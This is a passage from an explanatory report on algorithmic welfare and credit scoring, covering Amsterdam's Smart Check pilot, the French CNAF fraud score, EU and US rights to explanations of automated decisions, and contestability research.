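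Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low. This is plausible, since the training data contained far more suspicious cases than the city normally sees. Raising the threshold would have easily reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would have been about 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The real counts may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation.

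It is also uncertain how well the caseworkers would have screened the same applicants. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human also reviewed each application.

Being able to read the model did not help anyone foresee this outcome. Its curves could show how an applicant's assets affected the score, but the rate of wrongful flags also depends on who applies and what investigators find.

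### Why the city dropped it

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with so much bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not definitely rule out discrimination, but he wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

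Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions had also shown bias in the city's tests. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, thinks this evades the problem, and the ethical AI consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council did not need the report to be convinced, because the council had always said that the existing process was discriminatory too.

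The city's openness still allowed Lighthouse Reports to find the bias against parents, which the city had not looked for. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, and it gave them only the totals. They had to trust those totals, and the city could not reproduce all of its earlier results exactly.

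A public description can also go out of date. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for Smart Check, was last edited in September 2025 and correctly lists the model as "out of use". But it still says that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, although the pilot had cast doubt on both claims.

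### From refusal to publication in France

The CNAF pays housing, family and low-income benefits to 13.8 million households. Every month, its software scores each household's risk of a large overpayment, whatever the cause. Inspectors use a list ranked by score, highest first, to help choose whom to check. Of the checks the score prompted in 2024, the fund classified only 7% as fraud.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, asked the fund for its code after benefit recipients complained that checks kept falling on the poorest people. Bastien Le Querrec, a lawyer at the association, describes what followed in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*. The fund refused, arguing that publishing the code would compromise its fight against fraud. In December 2022 the commission that advises on access to official documents said the fund could keep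 the current version secret but had to release the old ones. In 2023 the association received two old versions, with some criteria blacked out because the fund was still using them.

With the code, the association could invent a household, change one of its circumstances and see how the score changed, without needing data about real people. In the simulations, the score rose as a household accumulated signs of poverty, and the criteria included receiving the disabled adults' allowance. The association published the results in November 2023, but the fund had already replaced the formulas they described.

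In October 2024 fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. On 15 January 2026, while the case was still open, the fund published the code of a new version it had begun using that month. Five days later it still defended the secrecy of the current code in a brief that did not mention the publication, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026). The association then asked for the version in use when the case began, but had received no reply when it filed its own brief on 30 January.

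### What the published code contains

The new score is a logistic regression, which the fund says it chose because people can understand it. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) lists the score's variables and explains most of them. The score estimates the likelihood of an overpayment that totals at least €600 and lasts at least six months. It has two formulas, with 17 and 11 variables, because France has started to fill in income declarations automatically for two of the main benefits. The first formula covers the months before this change and will be out of use by March 2027.

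The fund gives the effect of each circumstance as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and each odds ratio multiplies them. These examples come from the first formula:

| Circumstance | Odds ratio | Households with a large overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| No in-work benefit (*prime d'activité*) | 1 | 11% |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 42% |
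| No minimum income benefit (RSA) | 1 | 15% |
| RSA below €545 a month | 1.3 | 33% |
| No income | 1 | 15% |
| Income from 0.6 to 1 times the minimum wage | 1.1 | 26% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 4% |

Suppose a household with an odds ratio of 1 on every factor has an 8% risk (an invented figure), or odds of 0.087. Another household has a partner without work (1.3), total benefits between €200 and €1,400 a month (1.5), an in-work benefit above €250 (2.7) and an income just below the minimum wage (1.1). These odds ratios multiply to 5.8, so its odds are 0.50 and its risk is 33%. A couple who both work (0.8) and earn twice the minimum wage (0.5) have a risk of about 3%.

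Any household can now make this calculation with the published constant and its own records, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with his COMPAS score.

A list of variables is much less useful without the odds ratios. France's employment agency has tested a decision tree that selects jobseekers for checks on whether they are looking for work. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique* (2026) reports that the association knows the tool's 26 variables but not the rules that combine them, so it cannot simulate which groups the tool targets most.

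The CNAF did not publish its training data. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports La Quadrature du Net's objection that without the data, nobody outside can check whether the score reproduces or amplifies social bias. The objection is partly right. With the code alone, outsiders can calculate the score of any hypothetical household, but they cannot work out how many single mothers are among the highest scorers, because that depends on how often different circumstances occur together in real families.

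However, the data seem better than Amsterdam's. They come from 12,000 files that the fund picked at random to check in 2022 and 2023, so they include households that no official had found suspicious. The percentages in the last column of the table are from this sample. The fund can't simply publish such detailed family records, but it could run outsiders' tests and return totals, as Amsterdam did.

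### The discrimination claim

The coalition, which grew to 25 organisations in January 2026, accuses the fund of indirect and direct discrimination. Its evidence for indirect discrimination comes mainly from the fund itself. The CNAF had told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, but in October 2025 its statisticians compared households with the top 5% of scores with all others. According to La Quadrature du Net, single parents, especially women, were overrepresented in the top group, as were families with children, unemployed people and households with incomes below the minimum wage.

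So were households with a member from outside the European Union. The fund had excluded nationality, gender and address, but other variables evidently carried some of the same information. Optum's cost score was not neutral either, even though it left out race.

The fund disputes that its own study is reliable or significant. Inspectors check far fewer than 5% of households, so in principle the people they visit could differ from the group in the study. The coalition replies convincingly that inspectors check almost all households in the top 1%, according to the minutes of the fund's ethics committee, and that the pattern is very unlikely to disappear there.

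The claim of direct discrimination concerns the variables used in the score. French law prohibits treating people worse because of their family situation or economic vulnerability, among other grounds, unless doing so is a necessary and appropriate means to a legitimate aim. The coalition accepts that the fund must use such facts to calculate benefits, but argues that using them to decide whom to check is different, because a characteristic with an odds ratio above 1 exposes a household to more checks.

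The fund replies that some benefits produce more errors than others. Recipients of the RSA and the in-work benefit have to declare their income every three months, under rules that are hard to understand, and their income often varies. The random checks support this claim. Large overpayments were almost four times as common among households with more than €250 of in-work benefit as among those without any. Wealthier households make fewer costly mistakes partly because they receive less in benefits. The fund adds that households with no income score lower than those with a small income because they have less to misreport, and that random selection would subject households with no income to more checks.

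This shows that the score is not just a prejudice against poor people, but it does not show that the checks are fair. The errors come largely from rules the state wrote, and the extra checks fall on the people who must follow the most difficult ones. The score also looks only for overpayments, although a quarter of the money the fund corrects after checks is money it owed to recipients. The fund defends this choice by pointing out that after two years 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected, compared with 10% of underpayments.

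CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) also plays down the score's importance, emphasising that it guides less than 1% of all checks and that a human decides on each one. But 92% of all checks are automatic data comparisons. The score prompts 46% of inspectors' in-person checks, which are the most intrusive.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, has largely sided with the coalition. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* reports that the authority's unpublished opinion, which journalists have seen, found that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established". The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, and relies partly on that court's ruling about credit scores.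 Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) reports that the written phase was to end in January 2026 and that the coalition expected a hearing in the spring. It is unclear whether the Conseil d'État has ruled since.

### Whether publication helps people evade checks

The fund's original reason for secrecy was that cheats would learn how to avoid a high score. This is only a danger if people can change a variable without giving up the money they want to keep, and they can't do that with most variables in the French score. Parents can't alter a child's age, for example. A household could lower its score by claiming less in benefits or declaring more income, but then it would have less of an overpayment to hide. People who have made an honest mistake don't know about it, so they have no reason to evade detection.

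One variable is easier to exploit. The state now fills in income declarations for the RSA and the in-work benefit, and recipients can correct the amounts. The second formula multiplies the odds by 2.9 if a household has corrected its income downwards in at least two declarations, by more than €150 a month on average, and a specialist unit has not verified the corrections. Someone who wants to hide income can read this and keep the corrections to €140 a month. The fund could have kept that threshold secret and published everything else.

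The fund could also measure whether evasion occurs, because it checks 6,000 households at random every year, whatever their scores. If people learned to manipulate the published variables, these checks should begin to find more large overpayments among households with low scores. The score has been public for less than a year, so there is little evidence yet. But the fund weakened its argument that secrecy was necessary when it published a score it was already using.

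In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2018), the philosopher Paul de Laat concludes that, for the time being, developers should disclose everything to oversight bodies but normally not to the public. He considers four objections to full public disclosure: datasets contain private information, people may game a model they can read, companies may lose their competitive edge, and the public would learn little from complex models anyway. He also wants developers to use interpretable models, or at least to explain the results afterwards.

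His proposal is sensible for the training data, since nobody should be able to look up a neighbour's income in a public file. It is less suitable for the formulas, because neither Amsterdam nor the CNAF was protecting a product from competitors, and both used models that outsiders can understand. Only his objection about gaming applies to them, and in France it seems to justify withholding very little.

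Oversight bodies also missed things that outsiders noticed. France's data protection authority authorised the CNAF's targeting in 2010, but the public dispute began more than a decade later, when an association ran the old code. In Amsterdam the official advisers approved Smart Check, the benefit recipients opposed it, and journalists discovered the bias against parents. An oversight body might have found the same problems had it looked. Publication lets people investigate without waiting for a regulator, though few benefit recipients can do so without help from an association or a newsroom.

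### Whether to predict people's behaviour at all

De Zwart thought no amount of testing could have made Smart Check acceptable, because the city should not judge citizens by patterns in other people's past behaviour. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, makes a more general argument against decisions about individuals based on machine-learned predictions of what will happen to them or what they will do, which it calls predictive optimization. The paper reviews 387 reports, articles and web pages and examines eight applications in detail, including COMPAS. It concludes that such systems tend to fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, efficiency and fairness.

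Some of their objections concern the prediction itself. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they predict something else. The training data rarely match the setting where the model will be used. Many social outcomes depend on events that no dataset contains, which limits the accuracy of any model. Technical corrections do not reliably remove differences in performance between groups.

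The other objections concern the decision. An accurate prediction may not tell an official what to do, as with the asthma patients. People change their behaviour in response to the model. Giving people a serious chance to contest each decision takes staff time, which uses up the savings that justified the system. Angelina Wang and colleagues found that all these objections applied to each of their eight cases and that redesign could not easily avoid them. They therefore want developers to prove that a system is justified before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm.

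Smart Check illustrates several of these points, since the city trained it on data with too many suspicious cases and its correction for nationality did not last. But Smart Check and the French score differ in an important way from COMPAS, the argument's main target, because they estimate whether a file contains an error now, which an inspector can check. Nobody can verify at sentencing COMPAS's estimate of what a defendant may do in the next two years. A wrong welfare flag can still lead to a distressing investigation, but the person has a chance to show that nothing is wrong.

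The usual reply to such arguments is that officials also make predictions, and make them badly. Amsterdam's figures support this, since its caseworkers wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. But the comparison is fair only if the alternative to the model is the caseworkers' unaided judgement, and checks could also be random. French deputies proposed this in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. Where there was no sign of fraud, officials would choose whom to check at random, regardless of income, family situation or benefits.

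Random checks give every household the same chance of selection, and nobody can game them, but they disturb many more people for each error found. In the French random sample, 18% of households had a large overpayment, so the fund would have to check about 556 households to find 100 large overpayments. It would need to check only about 238 if it limited checks to households with more than €250 of in-work benefit, where the share was 42%. Random selection would spread the burden more evenly, though. In 2024 the fund made 166,000 checks based on its score, enough to cover about 1.2% of households. If it had chosen households at random, each would have had about a 1.2% chance of a check, whereas under the current system those with the highest scores are almost certain to be checked.

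The choice between these methods depends on the relative weight given to the total number of checks and to their distribution. The coalition also disputes that the score is more effective than other ways of choosing checks, and argues that European data protection law requires the fund to prove that it is. Angelina Wang and colleagues want a similar burden of proof. The fund has promised to compare the new score with two simpler methods, a random draw and a selection of the households with the largest benefits, which would provide some of that proof.

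Automatic income declarations can prevent some errors without predicting who will make them, and they help every recipient. The fund expects the declarations to reduce mistakes considerably for the RSA and the in-work benefit, but it plans to use some of the staff time saved for more checks based on the score.

A prediction is also easier to justify if a mistake does the person little harm. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The CNAF already uses its data to tell people about benefits they may be missing. Someone flagged by mistake in such a system receives an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an inspector.

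### Automated refusals in South Africa

People can lack recourse even when no learned model is involved. South Africa pays a Social Relief of Distress grant of 370 rand a month to adults with almost no income. Software checks each application against government databases and bank records and rejects people who appear to have other means. The rules are fixed and would fit on a page, but a database may be out of date, and a single transfer from a relative can look like income.

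The campaign group #PayTheGrants and the Institute for Economic Justice took the government to court over these rules. They complained that people could apply only online and could not submit new evidence on appeal. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour. The government's appeal against the ruling was still pending in August 2026. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects needs an official who will look at her bank statement and can change the result, rather than an explanation of a complicated formula.

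## The European right to an explanation of a credit score

European data protection law gives people, in certain cases, a right to the kind of human review that the South African applicant needs. A dispute over a phone contract has clarified what a company must first explain to them.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had found her credit standing too weak. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had carried out the check. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the customer, identified as CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that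 a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

The company had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This information implied that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the profile used for the phone contract, where she was rated as unable to pay €10 a month.

In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the company had broken the law. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that CK had been told enough. She went to court again. This time the judges appointed an expert, who thought she should receive at least:

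- the personal data behind the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the company had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data get the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether its account was true. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how much of this the law required.

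### Who owes the explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents to it. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

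Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask whether they were subject to an automated decision and, if so, demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them. A right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right.

Credit agencies also argued that they only calculate scores and leave the decision to the lender. The Court of Justice rejected this defence in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency (C-634/21). It held that calculating a score automatically is a decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on that score when it grants or refuses a contract. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, since the lender usually doesn't know how the score was calculated and the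 agency, which does know, could say that it had made no decision.

The Court had suspended CK's case until it decided SCHUFA. The Vienna court then replied that its questions were still open, because SCHUFA had not settled what an explanation must contain.

### What the explanation must contain

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation (C-203/22). The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

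The Court reasoned that the right to an explanation is meant to help people contest decisions, which they can't do well without understanding the reasons for them. An explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula on its own isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every computing step. But a company can't refuse to explain because its model is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

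The right to an explanation sets a minimum for what a company must explain. It does not forbid the company from publishing its formula, although the English headline of CDBF's banking-law comment, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, could give that impression. By the same standard, a French household given only the welfare fund's published formula would not have received an explanation.

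The Court also dealt with the contradiction in CK's file. If the company had withheld the profile it gave the phone operator, CK could obtain it through the ordinary right of access to her own data. If the company had produced two different results, it had to explain the difference. The right of access also lets people check whether the data about them are correct, which may help an applicant more than any explanation of the logic behind the score.

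A company that claims a trade secret must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. In the Loomis case, by contrast, the Wisconsin court upheld the sentence although no judge had seen the COMPAS formula.

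The judgment gives people less help in checking whether an explanation is true. CK suspected that the company's account was false only because it contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a plausible account, she could not have tested it. The comparison scores that the expert wanted contain other people's data, so they also go to the authority or court first. Checking the company's account then depends on officials having the time and expertise to do it. The process is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's answer. The case then went back to Vienna, because the Court does not decide the dispute itself.

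### One refusal explained in three ways

An invented case shows how much depends on the form of the explanation. Nora applies for a phone contract, and a credit agency scores her with this formula:

score = 450 + 0.04 × monthly income in euros − 80 × number of unpaid debts + 10 × years at current address

The operator accepts anyone with at least 500 points. The agency's records give Nora an income of €2,000, one unpaid debt and two years at her address, so her score is 450 + 80 − 80 + 20 = 470, and the operator refuses her. The debt actually belongs to another woman with the same name, and Nora has never heard of it. The agency could write to her in any of these ways:

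| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| List of features | "Your score took account of your income, your unpaid debts and the time you have lived at your address." |
| Counterfactual | "With a monthly income of €2,750 instead of €2,000, you would have been accepted." |
| Procedure applied to her data | "We start from 450 points. Your income of €2,000 added 80. One unpaid debt of €140 from March 2024 took away 80. Two years at your address added 20. Your total was 470, and the operator requires 500." |

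Lipton's two conditions for contestability apply here: the reasons must be open to disproof, and there must be a way to change the decision if they prove false.

In practice, the list fails the first condition. The same sentence is true of every applicant, so Nora can't find a mistake in it to dispute or correct. She could equally take "unpaid debts" to mean that her file lists some or that the agency checked and found none.

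The counterfactual states that Nora would have got the contract with an income of €2,800. If she really earned that much, she would see at once that the agency had the wrong figure and that correcting it would get her the contract. But her income is recorded correctly, so she learns only that she would need to earn more. It is just as true that she would have reached 500 points after five years at her address, or 550 without the debt. The agency chooses which counterfactual to send, and only the one about the debt would have led her to the mistake.

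The worked sum meets the first condition best. Nora can compare each line with her own papers, and she will notice the debt. She can also calculate that removing it gives her 550 points, so she knows the mistake was decisive.

Even then, the letter alone can't meet the second condition. The GDPR lets Nora have wrong data corrected, but someone at the agency has to recalculate the score and someone at the operator has to reconsider the refusal. Glenn Rodríguez's COMPAS score stayed the same even after a prison official acknowledged the error in the report.

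The sum also doesn't settle whether a €140 debt should lower Nora's score as much as €2,000 of income raises it, or whether people who move house often deserve a lower score. And the agency can write such a letter only because its formula adds up separate terms. If it used hundreds of decision trees instead, it would need a post-hoc method to divide the score among the features. If the resulting lines did not match how the score arose, they would arguably fall short of the Court's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied".

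### Whether an explanation can show that a refusal was wrong

The mistake in Nora's case was in the data. An applicant may instead suspect that the model misjudged her, but explanations prove less about this than many researchers had assumed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine what an applicant can infer from common types of explanation. They distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, in which a person accepts the decision as correct and tries to get a better one next time, for example by paying off a loan.

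To define a wrong decision, they compare what the bank did with two standards. Suppose that a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and accepts applicants whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ:

- The normatively correct decision is to accept exactly those people who would in fact repay. "Normatively" refers here to the bank's own aim, which may or may not be a good one.
- The epistemically correct decision is to accept a person if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability that someone with her features x repays.
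- The actual decision is to accept her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ stands for her features as the bank has recorded them.

An applicant has good grounds for a reversal if she can show that the actual decision differs from one of the two correct decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues looked for explanations that would reveal such a difference in a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. One counterfactual explanation they found was that the model would have accepted a rejected applicant if he had asked for a loan of 1,382 instead of 1,344.

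This doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, although it looks absurd because a larger loan is normally harder to repay. If two almost identical applications deserve the same answer, one of the model's decisions is wrong, but the mistake could be the acceptance.

In a simplified version of an example from the paper's proofs, a bank accepts people whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%, but its model doubles the figure for everyone whose true chance is below 50%. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. A very similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and is accepted. The counterfactual exposes a real fault in the model, but the bank was right to refuse the first applicant and should have refused the second too.

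The paper proves similar limits for other methods. LIME imitates the model around a single case with a simple weighted sum. If LIME indicates that asking for more money raises the chance of approval, and this is wrong, then some of the model's probabilities for similar people must be wrong. But the errors may be too small to change any decision. For example, the model might estimate 80% when the true figure is 60%, and the bank would accept the person either way. Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model almost always gives the same result, can reveal only that the model decides some similar case wrongly.

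The German example came from a decision tree that the researchers had let grow without limit. The tree classified about 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for about 70%, so the example can't show how often a well-built model behaves like this. The proofs don't depend on the example, however. People's intuitions about loans are often wrong, but the proofs apply even if the applicant's intuition is correct.

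### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would help an applicant more. One is proof that the bank used wrong data about her, as in Nora's case. They want applicants to be able to run the model on a limited number of inputs, so that she can check whether correcting the data changes the result. If the bank accepted the correction but rejected the new result, it would have to doubt its own model.

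People can also present evidence that the model never considered. If a detector flags a student's work as cheating, the student can produce earlier drafts and handwritten notes. In theory, decisions based on more relevant evidence are on average at least as accurate. But no one has trained a model on the notes, so a person has to judge how much they count, and the student and the school end up negotiating.

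They also want applicants to know whether equally good models would have disagreed about them, as many rule lists did about defendants in the COMPAS data. If a bank could have chosen any of 100 such models, and 30 of them would accept the applicant while 70 would refuse her, then:

probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ min(30%, 70%) = 30%

If 70 of 100 models refuse an applicant and 30 accept her, at least 30% of the models must be wrong, whichever decision is correct. That figure is striking, but it is a weaker reason to reverse the refusal than the paper suggests. It describes the bank's way of choosing a model, while the applicant wants to know about her own refusal. If refusing her is correct, the model that refused her is right and the 30 that would accept her are wrong. The disagreement shows that her case is uncertain and deserves a human review, but not that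 she should get the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. The right to express one's view could cover new documents, and the right to an explanation could cover trial runs of the model. The Court has suggested only that a company might tell a person how changes in her data would affect the result, which is less than letting her run the model. Banks would also object to the cost of training many models and to the risk that outsiders could copy theirs. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without this evidence the right to contest may become meaningless, and that an organisation unable to support that right should perhaps not automate the decision.

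### When a counterfactual is useful

Counterfactuals work better if the aim is only to get a review. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) separate the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. For a review, they require only enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error. An applicant who learns "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview" clearly has enough, even without proof that she would have been good at the job. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion partly because they leave discrimination aside and consider only whether the prediction was right.

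Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. Advice about how to succeed next time concerns things that people can change, such as doing an extra internship. Evidence of discrimination usually concerns race, age or other fixed traits, so one sentence can't provide both. Companies also have a reason to send only the advice, since sending evidence of discrimination may lead to a lawsuit.

Testing for every kind of discrimination takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a black woman even if she were white, and even if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man, so the test would have to change both characteristics at once to reveal the problem. With five characteristics that a company must not use, there are 31 combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

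Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are the wrong tool for catching simple mistakes in the data. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the error if the bank happened to tell her that she would have qualified with a lower ratio that was still above her real one. It would be much easier to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

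One proposal would let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. An applicant may not realise which facts about herself matter. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests, might not have guessed that the tests had anything to do with his illness. The limit is needed because the answers can reveal private data or let someone reconstruct the model. Case workers also cost money, so the proposal would lose much of the advantage of counterfactuals, which were attractive largely because computers can produce them cheaply.

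Some critics want to replace individual explanations with other safeguards. In 2025, Grote and a co-author argued for a system closer to the approval of medicines, in which independent institutions establish that a model is safe. Huang and Grote reply that this would leave the affected person with no part in the process. But the two approaches can coexist. A regulator can find that a score is unfair to thousands of people, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health-care score, but it is unlikely to discover that the debt attributed to Nora belongs to someone else.

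Both papers consist of arguments, proofs and constructed examples, and neither reports a test of whether real applicants who received better information won more of their disputes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates the practical test that the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale set in 2017. Under that test, even an accurate account of which features mattered is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

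### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions that are automated or that draw strongly on an automated score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, education, public benefits and credit, but not to critical infrastructure. A person can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

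This may not help people who want credit. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) holds that Article 86 does not apply to consumer credit scoring, although systems that evaluate creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. The likely reason is that Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. For loans, that law includes the new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. The right under the directive applies whenever automated processing is "involved" in the credit assessment, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The paper adds that the content of the right is still unclear. The directive would probably not have helped CK, since a monthly fee for a phone service is not normally a loan.

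The start date of Article 86 is also uncertain. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to December 2027. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new date of 2 December 2027 applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and anyone who assumes every deadline has moved may overlook duties that still apply.

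Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, are postponed. An organisation that receives a request for an explanation before December 2027 can argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, and a court may have to decide whether that argument is correct.

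### American notices of refusal

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so American applicants don't face the European dispute over what counts as automated.

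The official commentary on the rule accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose that such people had these averages under Nora's formula:

| | Nora | People who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +80 | +70 | +10 |
| Unpaid debts | −80 | −40 | −40 |
| Time at address | +20 | +25 | −5 |

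Her notice would give unpaid debts as the main reason and perhaps add her short time at the address. It would not mention income, because she did better than average on it. The counterfactual in the earlier letter was a higher income. Both explanations are true of the same formula, but the notice would point her to the mistake.

If the lender relied on a credit report, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. Nora could then get a free copy and dispute the debt, and the agency would normally have to investigate within 30 days. This largely meets Lipton's second condition, because the notice is tied to a procedure for correcting errors. But the lender doesn't have to reverse its refusal if the report is corrected, so Nora may have to apply again.

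The notices are less informative than the European explanation could be. The lender doesn't have to say how many points a factor took off her score or why it matters, so Nora couldn't tell whether the debt was decisive. But she would be told the factors, or that she had a right to ask for them, whereas CK had to know about Article 15 and fight for years to use it.

### A medical student who built his own test

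American job applicants have no equivalent right to the reasons for a rejection. *Chad vs. the Algorithm* (Feathers, 2026), a WIRED story, describes the case of Chad Markey, a medical student in New Hampshire who was applying for a residency, the hospital training that American doctors do after medical school. Hospitals rejected him without giving reasons, so he built his own test of the screening software in Python.

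Markey had taken leaves of absence because of an illness that left him unable to walk for six months. According to Futurism, he explained this in a letter with his applications, but his records categorised the leaves as "voluntary". He suspected that a program might have classed him as someone who had chosen to stop studying because of that word.

He suspected Cortex, software made by a company called Thalamus. Cortex gathers application documents into a dashboard for hospital staff, and has been free since July 2025 to every residency programme that uses the national application service. AAIM's *Thalamus Resources for Internal Medicine* describes it as using AI and other technologies to streamline application review.

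Thalamus' *AI Hub* promises "No automatic filtering, selection or rejection" and no "black box" scoring, and states that Cortex has no AI features currently in use. But the same page lists standardising grades in Cortex among the company's uses of AI, and Thalamus' *Data & Analysis* describes a tool for Cortex that uses a large language model to identify applicants interested in an academic career. The company may have switched these features off, or it may use "AI features" in a narrower sense, but an applicant can't tell which.

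Markey's method resembles La Quadrature du Net's simulations with the French welfare score, except that the association had the actual code. An outside test can show that this kind of software can misread a word like "voluntary", which is a good reason to ask questions. To establish that it misread a particular application, the tester would need the hospital's version of the software, its settings and a record of what staff saw. Even if the software displayed his leaves of absence misleadingly, a tired doctor with hundreds of applications might have rejected him for another reason.

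His letter is a good example of the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to consider. Because "voluntary" was correct as an administrative category, correcting the record would not have helped him, and he needed someone to read the letter.

Employers may eventually have to answer such questions in court. The law firm Kelley Drye's *The Algorithm Ate My Residency (And Other Stories for Employers)* warns that companies using screening tools they don't understand should expect requests for data and claims of discrimination.

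In Europe, an applicant in Markey's position could use Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR to ask whether the hospital had made an automated decision about him. If the hospital replied that its doctors read every application and made up their own minds, he would have no right under that article to an explanation of the software's logic. Article 86 of the AI Act might then require the hospital to describe the software's role, since recruitment is on the high-risk list, but only if the software counted as an AI system and the hospital had based its decision on the output.

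## ChatGPT as a classifier of US humanities grants

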